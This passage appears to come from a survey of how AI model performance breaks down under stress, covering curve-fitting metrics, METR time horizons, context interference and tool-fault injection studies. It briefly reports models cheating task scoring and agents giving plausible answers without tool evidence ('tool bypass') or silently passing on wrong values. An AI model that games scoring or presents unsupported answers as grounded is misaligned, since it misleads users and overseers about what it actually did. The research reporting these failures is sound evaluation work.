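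Their overall robustness index shows how a reasonable-looking summary can go wrong. It strips out $a$ and $d$ so that only the shape of the curve counts, then scores each curve by how much of the noise range it spends below the others. The cancer-death network comes out as the most robust of five, with 0.99 out of 1, even though its error doubles at a noise level of 0.055, earlier than any other. The heart-disease classifier comes fourth with 0.28, and its error has not quite doubled at 1.0, the highest level in the experiment. The index measures progress towards each curve's own ceiling, and the fitted ceiling for cancer deaths is 242 times the baseline error. At a noise level of 1.0, that network's error is more than 90 times its baseline, yet this is only 39% of the way up. (Part of the multiple may come from a flattering baseline, since Levene and Harris tested this network on the same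 31 data points they had trained it on.)

The area under the curve can be measured without choosing a single level. However, for an S-curve whose fall lies well inside the tested range, the area nearly equals the midpoint, so it adds little. C gets 70 and A gets 50 because C fails later. The suddenness of C's fall does not affect its score, so a system with A's midpoint and C's sudden fall would also get 50. The area is more useful if the tester weights each stress level by how often it occurs in practice, because it then gives the average performance a user can expect.

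None of these numbers tests for a cliff. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, do so directly in their experiments on agents that lose track of a simulated world. They ran 100 trials at each level of difficulty and asked whether success fell by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring levels. The Miettinen–Nurminen score test they used computes

$$T=\frac{d-0.30}{\text{SE}}.$$

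Here $d$ is the observed drop in the success rate from one level to the next, and SE is its standard error, calculated from the two success rates that best fit the data if the true drop is exactly 30 points. Song and Cai required significance at the 1% level, which means a $T$ above about 2.33. A fall from 95 successes to 50 qualifies, but a fall from 95 to 60 does not, because a true drop of 30 points or less could easily produce it.

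This improves on judging a chart by eye, but the result depends on the spacing of the levels. A would count as a cliff if it were tested only at 25 and 75, where it drops from 84% to 16%, while C would not if it were tested at levels 2 apart, because it never drops by more than 25 points between them. In Song and Cai's main experiment, the agents had to keep track of 5, 10, 20 or 40 items, so an "abrupt" fall was one that happened within a doubling of the number of items. They also ran a finer scan to locate the fall. They chose the puzzle for their confirmatory experiments partly because success in pilot runs had dropped by at least 20 points between neighbouring levels, so their results are good evidence that cliffs exist but weak evidence of how common they are.

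### Task length as a stress

The best-known measurements of AI progress also measure a point of failure, with task length as the stress. METR, a research non-profit, introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes on half of its attempts, where length is the time a human would need. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Human working time measures a task's difficulty here, and agents usually finish several times faster than humans when they succeed.

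METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model gets six runs per task, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated the scoring. METR then fits

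$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$. This is the same S-curve as before with the logarithm of task length on the stress axis. Reading it at 80% instead of 50% gives the 80% time horizon, which is the same model's point of failure for a stricter threshold.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On this curve, the ratio is $2^{\ln 4/\beta}$, and a smaller ratio means a steeper fall. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) relayed METR's estimates for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which give a ratio of 5.5. On the fitted curve, GPT-5's success rate would be 90% for tasks of about 9 minutes and 10% for tasks of about 34 hours, which are about 220 times as long.

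That is very gradual. The ratio would be 3.1 for the $r^n$ curve, whose fall spans a factor of 22, and close to 1 for a steep fall like C's. For Claude Opus 4.6, the first estimates in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of almost 14, which would make its decline even more gradual.

Estimates for the newest models are too uncertain to show much about steepness. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a later estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and too few tasks lay beyond its point of failure to determine the lower half of the curve well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned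 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities of public models relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A 99% horizon is also hard to measure. It would interest anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but METR doesn't report one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could dominate the result.

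The meaning of the gap between the horizons is also somewhat uncertain. METR looked at tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the gradual slope therefore comes from differences between tasks of similar length. Retrying may help a user with a task from the mixed group but is unlikely to help with one that the model has always failed.

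### Sharp scores from gradual changes

When every step of a task has to be right, small changes in accuracy per step cause large changes in the score, which follows the $r^n$ curve. On 50-step tasks, an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 61% of its tasks. At 98% it completes 36%, at 95% it completes 8%, and at 90% it completes 0.5%.

Researchers argued about a version of this effect in the early 2020s, when they were plotting performance against model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored about as well as guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. Since size is a resource, these charts resemble performance curves read from right to left, and the jumps looked like cliffs.

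Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. An exact-match score counts a sum as correct only if every digit is right, just as the 50-step task succeeds only if every step does. When they scored the same kind of output by how far it was from the right answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero were getting a few answers right. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

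This argument explains where a jump can come from, but the jump can still matter. Someone who needs the correct total has no use for a sum with one wrong digit, so the exact-match curve is the relevant one for them. Accuracy per step is more useful for predicting the next collapse, because it starts to move while the completion rate is still high. With 50 steps, a fall from 99.9% to 99.8% accuracy per step doubles the error rate per step but lowers completion only from 95% to 90%.

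### Gradual averages and stretched scales

Averaging across tasks or runs can make abrupt failures look like graceful degradation. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks, each with a stress threshold below which it always succeeds and above which it always fails. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to 100, the average success rate falls steadily, by one percentage point per unit of stress.

Plotting the tasks separately reveals this, if there are enough runs. A cheaper check is the outcome consistency that Rabanser and colleagues compute from repeated runs. Each task gets a score of

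$$c=(2q-1)^2,$$

where $q$ is the share of runs in which the agent completed that task, and the outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. If the average success rate is 50% because half the tasks always succeed and half always fail, the consistency is 1. If every task is a coin toss, it approaches 0 as the number of runs grows. (With the five runs per task that Rabanser and colleagues used, coin tosses would still average 0.2.) Tracking this number as stress rises shows whether a slope comes from more tasks crossing their own cliffs or from growing unreliability on all of them.

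Rabanser and colleagues found only modest consistency on their two benchmarks, whereas Nguyen and Fithian found that most repeated runs on METR's tasks agreed. Both findings can be right because METR's tasks range from seconds to about 30 hours of human work, so many are far too easy or far too hard for any given model's results to vary much between runs.

The stress scale matters here too, as it did for the squares in Lohn's pictures. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced $\log_2 t$ with a flexible rising curve, fitted to the data and shared by all the models. They found that difficulty was almost flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are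 tenfold increases. The new curve predicted held-out results better than the old one on all 12 scores they used.

If a model's performance falls in that range, the decline seems gradual when plotted against minutes, because the tasks there take longer without getting harder. The same results show a steeper fall when plotted against estimated difficulty. The effect on the point of failure was large for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

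Some comparisons hold on any scale that keeps stress levels in the same order, including which system scores higher at a particular level and the order in which systems fail. Claims about steepness are weaker because they can depend on the scale. A falls from 90% to 10% between stress levels of about 17 and 83, and C does so between 66 and 74. C's range lies inside A's, so C has the narrower fall on every such scale. B falls between 16 and 24, which starts just before A's range, so a scale that stretched low levels enough could make B look more gradual than A. A claim that a system fails more steeply under noise than under memory loss means little without a common unit for the two.

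### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A 2025 controversy involved nearly all of these choices. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who can be together. The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move meant failure.

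Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning had a fundamental limit.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen with Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author, appeared within days. It argued that the lists of moves for large towers were too long for the models' output limits, and that the output sometimes included a note that the list was being cut short. It also pointed out that the models had scored zero on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Models did well on a tower of 15 discs when asked for a short program that would print the moves. Lawsen later explained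 that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

The objection about River Crossing is correct, but the one about output limits explains only part of the Hanoi results. A tower of $N$ discs takes at least $2^N-1$ moves. At roughly ten tokens per move, 10 discs need about 10,000 tokens and 13 discs about 82,000, while the models could write about 64,000. They therefore couldn't write out solutions for the largest towers, but the limit doesn't explain failures at 8 or 10 discs unless the reasoning had already used most of the tokens.

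Some of the apparent sharpness comes from the scoring and the scale. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 97% of towers with 5 discs, 77% with 8, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. Plotted against the number of discs, this looks like a collapse, although the model is as reliable on the last move as on the first. With any constant error rate, success falls from 90% to 10% as the number of moves grows 22-fold, which takes about 4.5 extra discs. A much narrower fall would suggest that something else happens at that size, for example that the model stops listing the moves. The shrinking amount of reasoning also suggests this kind of change.

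Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later retested models on both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, models handled more than 100 pairs without difficulty, so the collapse reported earlier had come from the unsolvable versions. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around 8 discs even when the researchers asked for the solution a few moves at a time, so output limits could not fully explain the failure.

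Meyerson and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They gave a model the strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh, short prompt, sampling repeatedly until one answer was far enough ahead in the vote. The system solved a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Voting cut the error rate per move, and the short prompts kept earlier moves from piling up in the context. The point of failure measured on this puzzle therefore depends on the model, its prompt, its output limit and the software around it, and a tester has to report all of them along with the number of discs.

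## Interference inside the context: distractors, outdated facts and long inputs

Meyerson and colleagues could keep every prompt short, but most agents can't. As their contexts fill with old tool results, outdated figures and documents that are only partly relevant, their performance often falls, a decline practitioners call context rot.

As a context fills, the input usually gets longer and contains both more irrelevant text and more items that could be mistaken for the answer. These three stresses differ greatly in how much damage they do, and researchers can separate their effects only by varying one while holding the others constant.

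### How text competes for attention

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier tokens into the computation of the next one. It gives each earlier token a score for how well it matches what the computation needs, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the token holding the answer has score $s^*$ and the other tokens have scores $s_j$, the answer's share is

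$$a^*=\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose the answer scores 12 points higher than any irrelevant token. Even with 32,000 irrelevant tokens in the context, it keeps 84% of the attention. Adding a single rival that scores as high as the answer cuts this to 46%, and nine such rivals cut it to 10%. But length is harmless here only because the gap is so wide. With a gap of 8 points, the 32,000 irrelevant tokens alone would leave the answer with 9%. (Real models run many such computations in parallel, so this is only a sketch.)

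Outdated facts are hard for this mechanism to handle. An old account balance matches a question about the balance roughly as well as the new one does, so both tend to score highly. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that standard attention includes every stored token in every computation and has no separate way to inhibit stale ones. The model can learn to give stale tokens low scores, but they stay in the context.

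### Neutral text, odd text and rival answers

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested these stresses on five small open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu kept the context's length and the statement's position fixed and changed only the text around the statement.

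Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly at every length up to 32,000 tokens when the filler was neutral text, such as random words or one repeated sentence. When Liu instead used statements about secret codes as filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more.

Most of the drop in scores came from statements that gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97% to 100% without such a statement and 25% to 52% with at least one. Statements about the codes of other things made little difference.

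However, nothing in these contexts shows which of the river's codes is correct. With one rival, even a perfect reader would guess right only half the time. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 rivals on average, so a perfect reader would score about 2%. The experiment is good evidence that neutral text does little to lower accuracy in this task, but weaker evidence about how well models handle rivals, because testing that requires a question with a definite answer.

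Liu also measured how much attention the correct statement received. Attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the statement's share of attention fell to about 0.35, roughly half its level in a short context. Below that level, the loss rose steeply. The attention above that level seems to act as a reserve, although Liu did not manipulate attention directly and so could not show that the drop in attention causes the failure.

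Some kinds of irrelevant text do more harm than others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, adding 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 57.5%, but adding the same length of blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

This bears on the claim in Du and colleagues' *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) that length does harm by itself. They hid the padding from the model's attention but still counted it in the numbering of positions. When Liu hid neutral text this way in the river task, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 percentage points, but leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Hiding text leaves long gaps in the numbering that models don't encounter in training, so the method probably measures the effect of unfamiliar input more than the effect of length.

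*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded prompts with irrelevant text to separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of candidate answers. Scores on its spelling questions dropped when models chose among 100 options. Gemini models and A.X-4.0 were fairly stable under padding, so length was probably a minor cause of their drop. Some other models did much worse with 100 options when the padding was English prose.

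A stable average score can also hide interference. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant context changed GPT-5.5's average score by at most half a percentage point at each of four reasoning settings, while individual answers flipped between right and wrong. If 4% of answers change from right to wrong and another 4% change from wrong to right, the average stays the same. Some answers would also flip between two runs of an identical prompt, so only the additional flips count as interference.

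### Proactive interference

Psychologists call it proactive interference when something learned earlier disrupts the recall of something learned later, as when an old phone number comes to mind instead of the current one. Wang and Sun (2025) turned this into a test for language models in *Unable to Forget*. Unlike the river task, their test has a well-defined right answer.

The model reads a stream of updates to a set of keys. The key "visual art", for example, might take the values Braque, Pollock, Basquiat and finally seascape. In the main experiment there were 46 keys, and each received between 3 and 400 values. Wang and Sun shuffled the updates to different keys together, but never put two updates to the same key in a row. They listed the keys in the prompt before and after the stream and asked for the latest value of each. They scored each key separately, so a mistake on one did not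 affect the scores for the others.

Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates per key, $n$:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a-b\log_2 n$$

Each doubling of the number of updates therefore lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, $b$. Going from 3 updates to 400 takes about seven doublings. A model whose accuracy falls from 100% to 0% over that range loses about 14 points per doubling, reaching 90% at about 5 updates and 10% at about 245. This is early decline, since the first few outdated values already lower accuracy and each further one lowers it less.

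Larger models declined more slowly. Wang and Sun sorted the models into four size classes, and the two largest classes both started with perfect accuracy. At 400 updates, the largest models still did relatively well, while all but one of the medium-sized models had fallen to 0%. In a regression on 30 models, size predicted resistance to interference, but context window length did not. Together the two explained only 26% of the variation, so other differences between models mattered a lot.

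The errors show that old values interfered with recall of new ones. With few updates, a wrong answer was usually one of the values just before the latest. With more updates, wrong answers came from further back in the stream, and under the heaviest load models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

Telling a model to forget the earlier values of a key raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered around the instruction's position. Reasoning before answering did not generally help. Inserting a fake exchange into the stream did help. In this exchange, the user asked for the current values, the assistant replied, and the user announced a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well at 150 updates as it did at 30 to 45 without the exchange.

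Accuracy declined early and gradually only when the updates were shuffled. When they came in strict order, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates, which differed between models, and then dropped abruptly to almost zero. One possible reason is that shuffling makes some keys much harder than others, so they fail at different points and the average falls slowly, while in an ordered stream all the keys fail together.

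*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found a related split between sessions under heavy proactive interference. Some sessions held up and others collapsed, with few in between. All 39 models in the study suffered more from proactive interference than from the reverse, in which newer information disrupts recall of older information. More than 97% of the wrong answers were silent failures, with no sign of uncertainty.

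Adding updates also lengthens the input, so Wang and Sun ran a control that kept the stream the same length and varied only the number of keys in the question. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100% when it had to report two keys and below 5% when it had to report all 46, a drop that input length cannot explain. The control does not isolate the effect of outdated values either, because each key in the question had the same number of them throughout. It shows that models become less accurate when they have to report many values at once.

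### Does performance collapse at a certain length?

Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, report a much more abrupt decline. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a thousand reading-comprehension questions and scored the answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer that runs from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.55 for texts that filled up to 40% of the model's maximum context of 131,072 tokens, but 0.30 at 50%. They placed the threshold for this drop at 43.2%, about 55,000 tokens, and attributed the drop to length itself.

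Their design does not support that conclusion. To avoid distortions from cutting or padding, they used every text at its natural length, so each length had different texts and questions. The questions about texts of 65,000 tokens may have been harder than those about texts of 50,000.

They also combined two datasets. Texts in the lowest tenth of the range came from SQuAD, which has short passages, and those from 20% upwards came from NarrativeQA, which has long stories. The flat stretch before the drop therefore combines results from two different tests, although the switch can't explain a drop between 40% and 50%.

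The agreement among their five methods for locating the threshold is weaker evidence than it seems. None of the methods could have found a threshold at 20% or 80% of the maximum context, because four searched only between 30% and 60% and the fifth searched between 35% and 55%. The first four also shared the same filtering rules.

Before the search, the researchers also removed every answer with a score of exactly 0 or 1. Any answer that contained the reference answer word for word scored 1, so this step removed the clearest successes along with the complete failures. The threshold therefore describes only answers that were partly right.

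Qwen2.5-7B may still have a real performance cliff in this range. Showing this would require testing the model on the same questions and evidence at several input lengths, with more than one kind of filler.

### Padding tests on newer models

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, ran a test closer to this. They had found that agents did worse after repeatedly rewriting their own notes, and wanted to rule out long contexts as the cause. They kept 50 test puzzles fixed and padded the prompt with randomly chosen puzzles of the same general kind. One version left out the padding puzzles' solutions, so the padding added length but no useful information, and another included them. They ran each condition ten times.

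| Padding | Model | Tokens, shorter prompt | Accuracy | Tokens, longer prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved puzzles | GPT-5.5 | 98,844 | 44.2% | 790,535 | 42.0% |
| Unsolved puzzles | GPT-5.4 | 98,844 | 28.2% | 790,535 | 24.6% |
| Solved puzzles | GPT-5.5 | 250,625 | 61.0% | 733,137 | 59.2% |
| Solved puzzles | GPT-5.4 | 250,625 | 43.4% | 733,137 | 41.2% |
| Solved puzzles | Claude Opus 5 | 250,625 | 87.6% | 733,137 | 86.0% |

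None of these declines is statistically significant. For GPT-5.5 with unsolved puzzles, the variation between runs is consistent with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 1. An eightfold increase in length caused nothing like the collapse reported for Qwen2.5-7B, so accuracy does not always fall substantially as inputs grow.

The result has two limits, though. The padding looked like the task but did not offer rival answers to it, so it resembles the statements about other things' codes in Liu's experiment. And because the shortest prompt already had almost 99,000 tokens, the test could not detect a decline at shorter lengths. There may have been one, because in another experiment on the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% without any added material, compared with 28.2% on the shortest prompt here. If the puzzles and settings were the same, it lost about 10 points over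 the first 99,000 tokens and fewer than 4 over the next 690,000.

Misleading advice did more harm than this padding. On 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes, its average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 38.5% when it was given notes that a model had rewritten over ten rounds. The notes were based on correct solutions, but Zhang and colleagues found that the rewriting had merged unrelated lessons and dropped the conditions under which they applied.

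*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) varied both the difficulty of the question and the distracting text. The models read descriptions of scientific papers and had to work out whether a chain of citations connected two of them. Changing the type of distracting text, for instance from computer code to essays, did not reliably change accuracy, and neither did more reasoning effort. But when the chain ran through 16 or 32 papers, GPT-5.6 models did no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, mostly because they answered "no". The context contained every citation they needed, but they often seem to have stopped searching too early.

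*LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. As inputs grew, models got clearly worse at learning patterns and at state tracking, which means following something that keeps changing, like the keys in Wang and Sun's stream. Longer state-tracking problems usually contain more changes to follow, so the decline in state tracking may not come from length itself. The study also told models not to use code for state tracking, though an agent at work could often use it.

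Mittal separated the effects of step count and context length on agents. With an ordinary context, each doubling of the steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. Padding the context lowered success overall but left this multiplier almost unchanged at 0.67. Compressing the context, a possible remedy for context rot, made the decline steeper, with a multiplier of 0.50, apparently because compression can remove information the agent still needs.

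### Several tasks in one prompt

A prompt can also overload a model when it contains only tasks to complete and no distractors. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a model had solved alone in three out of three attempts and put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them into one prompt. The tasks were independent, and the researchers graded each one separately. They also measured single-task accuracy in fresh runs, so that lucky successes during selection would not exaggerate the drop in accuracy when tasks were combined.

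Accuracy fell on all but two of the eight datasets, and the questions in those two need little reasoning. With ten tasks per prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the smaller open models generally lost more. Most responses used less than a quarter of the context window, so the models had not run out of space.

Li and colleagues explain the drop by an implicit reasoning budget. Nobody told the models to reason less, yet they spent fewer tokens on each task as the number of tasks, $k$, grew. If $T_i(k)$ is the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on task $i$ in a prompt with $k$ tasks, then approximately

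$$\frac{T_i(k)}{T_i(1)}\approx k^m,$$

with a median $m$ of −0.54 across models and datasets. At that value, a task in a group of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The ten tasks together get only 2.9 times as much reasoning as one.

Reasoning is cut by roughly the same proportion for every task, but only some tasks still get enough. Suppose one task needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning and gets 5,000 when it is alone. In a group of ten it gets about 1,440, which is still enough. Another task needs 4,000 and gets 6,000 alone, but only about 1,730 in the group, so it fails. Tasks that take long reasoning tend to have less surplus to lose, and they failed most often in the experiments.

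The tasks that failed were also fairly predictable for a given model. The drops for individual tasks correlated at 0.81 between groups of different sizes, but only at 0.24 between models. A list of one model's fragile tasks is therefore of limited use for another.

Two further results support the explanation. When the researchers cut reasoning short on single tasks, performance fell on the same kinds of tasks, generally by more. When they put fragile tasks in small groups and the others in large ones, they used 43% fewer tokens on average across seven datasets without losing accuracy. The second result is less direct evidence, because a smaller group also leaves fewer other tasks in the prompt to interfere. It is still unknown why models shorten their reasoning.

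The explanation is less certain for frontier models, because Li and colleagues analysed reasoning length by task only in open models. When GPQA-Diamond questions were given in random groups of six, Claude Opus 5 produced 18% fewer tokens per question, while most of the open models cut theirs by about two-thirds or more. Its accuracy on the full set fell by only 0.9 points. Either Opus 5 shortens its reasoning less, or something else contributes to its larger loss in groups of ten.

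Irrelevant text can shorten reasoning too. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, adding it cut gpt-oss-120b's reasoning from 2,041 tokens to 1,631 at the model's highest reasoning setting. The model's average score fell by only 0.4 points, so it probably didn't need all of its usual reasoning on most of those questions. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting used almost the same number of reasoning tokens either way.

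## Interference from outside: failing tools and changed interfaces

Distractors and outdated facts compete with the right information for a model's attention. A tool failure can keep that information out of the context entirely, and an interface change can prevent an agent from carrying out a clear plan.

### Where a tool call can fail

Suppose an agent has to find the price of a used car. Its request names a price tool and gives values for the tool's parameters, such as the car's model and year. A server receives the request, looks up the price and returns it. Several things can go wrong along the way:

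- The tool is missing because its operator has withdrawn it.
- The operator has renamed a parameter, say from "year" to "model_year", and the server rejects the old name.
- The server returns an explicit error, such as "access denied".
- No reply arrives within the time limit, so the call ends in a timeout.
- The result is malformed, with a string of symbols where a number should be.
- The result is a plausible wrong value, such as $14,900 for a car that costs $19,400.

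A retry may fix a timeout, but a renamed parameter requires a different request, and a missing tool requires another tool or an honest report to the user. A tool that returns a wrong but plausible value is harder to handle because nothing in the reply indicates an error. A timeout can also mean that the server carried out the request but the reply was lost, so a retry is harmless for a price lookup but can duplicate a booking.

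### A fault mix taken from real projects

Iannillo and colleagues wanted to inject such faults in realistic proportions, so they based the mix on the 57,240 discussion threads they had classified. The mix was 71% explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed content, and 10% delays and missing replies.

Their program, MCP-Injector, draws a fault from this mix at the first tool call of a run. A transient fault affects one call, while a permanent fault affects every later call in the run, whichever tool the agent tries.

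The study tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks, the software that runs the loop between a model and its tools. The frameworks were LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and a planner from an existing benchmark. Each combination of model and framework attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs: without the fault injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with the injector adding faults. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 10.

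Injected faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23, but about 93% of runs still finished, compared with 98% without them. An operator who checked only whether agents finished would have missed most of the damage. Even among tasks that an agent finished both with and without faults, the average score fell from 8.26 to 3.53.

The researchers sorted the 450 runs with faults into six classes:

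| Class | What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial degradation | The agent finished with a much poorer answer | 56% |
| Unaffected | The answer was about as good as without faults | 7–19%, depending on model and framework |
| Non-completion | The run timed out, hit its turn limit or crashed | 7% |
| Tool bypass | The agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from its tools | 6% |
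| Graceful degradation | The agent recognised that its tools were unavailable and fell back on something else | Part of the remainder |
| Catastrophic completion | The agent finished, but its answer had no useful content | Part of the remainder |

Here "graceful degradation" describes how an agent behaves in a single run, so it doesn't imply a gradual performance curve. The boundary between graceful degradation and catastrophic completion is debatable. In one run classed as catastrophic, the agent ended by apologizing that it couldn't run the divination tools it needed, which at least told the user that the work had not been done.

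Faults did not cause most of the tool bypass, since the same criteria flagged 21 runs without injected faults and 27 with them. In one run, an agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. It never called a tool, so it could not encounter a fault. Such runs make agents look more robust than they are. When runs that encountered no fault are excluded, the average score drops by 67% instead of 60%.

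The damage varied greatly between tasks. Scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about video games, but by only 19% on unit conversions, which a model can do without help.

Runs with at least one fault averaged 2.72, but the score did not fall further as the number of faults grew, most likely because the first fault was usually permanent and had already affected every tool. Of the 1,905 faults that MCP-Injector delivered, only nine were transient or intermittent. The experiment therefore mostly measures what agents can do when their tools stay broken for the whole run. It provides almost no evidence about recovery from brief faults, which are probably more common in practice than in this experiment.

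Agents in LangChain kept more of their performance than those in the other two frameworks, which lost 0.8 to 0.9 points more. This evidence is weak because the planner also made more calls and encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain. When a tool failed, the planner usually switched to another, which was sensible but could not work when the same fault affected all the tools.

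### Loud and quiet faults

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* examines whether agents notice faults. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks in areas such as trading, travel booking and file management, with at most one injected fault per trial. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters were "loud" because they produced an error message. The "quiet" fault was a wrong value in the correct format, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

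A language model then read what the agent wrote after the faulty result and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents treated 91.3% of loud faults and 58.8% of quiet ones as problems. The rates for the three loud faults were within one percentage point of each other, although these faults require quite different responses. The agents seem to react more to the error message than to the content of the result.

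The 58.8% figure probably overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when a call had worked correctly. If agents that miss a fault raise false alarms at the same rate, they detected about 44% of the quiet faults and 88% of the loud ones. The true rates could be higher, though, because an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

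The study also compared the final state of the simulated environment, such as its files or bookings, with the state the same model reached without a fault. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a missing tool matched a fault-free run 39.9% of the time, and runs with each of the other faults, including the quiet one, did so about 60% of the time.

This measure makes quiet faults look harmless because it covers only what the agent changed in the environment. If an agent reads a wrong price and passes it on to the user, the environment stays the same, so the trial can still count as a recovery even though the user received a wrong price with no sign of an error.

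In a test with two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, asking agents to check every result did not help them detect quiet faults. The detection rate was essentially unchanged (60.6% before, 59.6% after).

### Which kinds of interference do the most damage?

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen et al., 2026) added nine types of fault to existing tests of customer-service agents and function calling. In the main experiment, each tool call had a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five faults per task. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten sets of tasks. The largest drop was 46.7 percentage points, for Qwen3-4B on a set of retail tasks. The one apparent improvement, on a set of only 50 tasks, is within the margin of error.

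Qwen3-4B completed more tasks with quiet faults than with explicit errors: 21% with incomplete data, 29% with outdated values and 34% with factual errors, compared with 6% to 15% across the types of explicit error. This is consistent with the finding that agents notice quiet faults less often, because in this test an explicit error prevented the call from taking effect, while a quiet fault changed only the reply. For example, a cancellation can go through even if the confirmation shows the wrong date.

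Changes to an interface can do more damage than unreliable replies. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks, such as filling in forms and searching for items, on ten websites built for the study. It then repeated the tasks under six kinds of interference. The scores below are the average share of checkpoints the models passed.

| Condition | What changed | Average score |
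|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54% |
| Noise | Redundant, hidden or scrambled elements in the page's code | 50% |
| Failed actions | Clicks and text entries failed at random, with probability 0.35 | 46% |
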